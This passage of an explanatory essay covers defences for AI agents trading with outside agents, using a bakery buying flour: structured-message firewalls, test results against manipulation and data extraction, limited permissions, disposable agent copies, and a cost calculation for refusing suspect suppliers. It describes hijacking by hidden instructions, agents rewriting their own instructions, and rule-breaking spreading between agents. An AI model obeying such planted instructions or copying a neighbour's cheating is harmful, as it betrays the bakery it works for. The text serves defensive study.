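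Of the ways an agent can limit its exposure to a suspicious counterparty, structured messages have the best evidence from dealings between agents that work for different parties. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that arranged travel, housing and insurance with outside agents. Their system converts each incoming message into a fixed form, and an ordinary program then checks every entry. A form for buying flour, for example, might have fields for price, quantity, delivery date and certificate number, but none for "urgent, skip the test". The system replaces names with codes so that nobody can hide instructions in them. It also limits the personal details the assistant can share.

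The researchers tested 864 attacks. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the system cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 60% to 3%, and of attempts to extract private information from 84% to 10%. The assistant did its tasks about as well as before, or better.

A form can contain a lie, such as a forged certificate number, so the bakery would still need to test the flour. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers can hide instructions in parts of a valid message that a filter doesn't check. Unusual deals may not fit a form.

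Limited permissions reduce the damage if an attack gets through. An agent that reads suppliers' messages shouldn't be able to rewrite its own instructions, which were the main carrier in the *Mind Viruses* experiments. It also doesn't need access to the bakery's bank account to compare prices.

To deal with a risky supplier, the bakery can use a fresh copy of its agent, then delete that copy afterwards. The copy should return only fixed answers, such as "certificate forged: yes", because free-form notes could carry hostile instructions to the main agent. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement, but Vaid's results with fresh agents suggest that it would prevent most copying of rule-breaking. A separate reviewer is another option, although the reviewers that Hu and colleagues tested also rejected some honest work.

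### When contact is a reason to refuse

Whether these measures are enough depends on how likely the supplier is to attempt a hijacking. If the flagged supplier's flour can be tested in time to buy elsewhere, dealing with it is worth up to $37 more to the bakery than going straight to the alternative. Suppose a successful hijacking would cost the bakery $10,000. If 60% of attempts would succeed, the agent should refuse when the chance of an attempt is above 0.6%. If structured messages reduce the success rate to 3%, it should refuse only when that chance is above about 12%.

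A forged certificate alone is little reason to expect a hijacking, so the bakery can probably deal with the forger through a form. But if a flag for sending hidden instructions were as reliable as the bakery's detector, a flagged supplier would have a 27% chance of being an attacker, and the agent should use another supplier.

The evidence therefore supports protective refusal, fairly strongly for agents that send hostile instructions but only weakly for ordinary cheats. There is little support for permanent bans, because an infected agent is no longer dangerous once its owner cleans it. There is even less support for secondary refusal. In Vaid's networks, 56% of agents with a cheating neighbour stayed honest, so refusing every agent in contact with a cheat would have excluded more honest agents than dishonest ones.

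Of the ways rule-breaking can spread, only competitive pressure might justify punitive refusal. If a mill doesn't test its flour and the flour is bad, buyers who test it will leave to protect themselves, and the honest mill will keep its customers. But if a mill is cheaper because it evades taxes, buyers who look only after themselves will keep choosing it. The honest mill will then stay under pressure to evade taxes too, unless the authorities act or some buyers agree to pay more.
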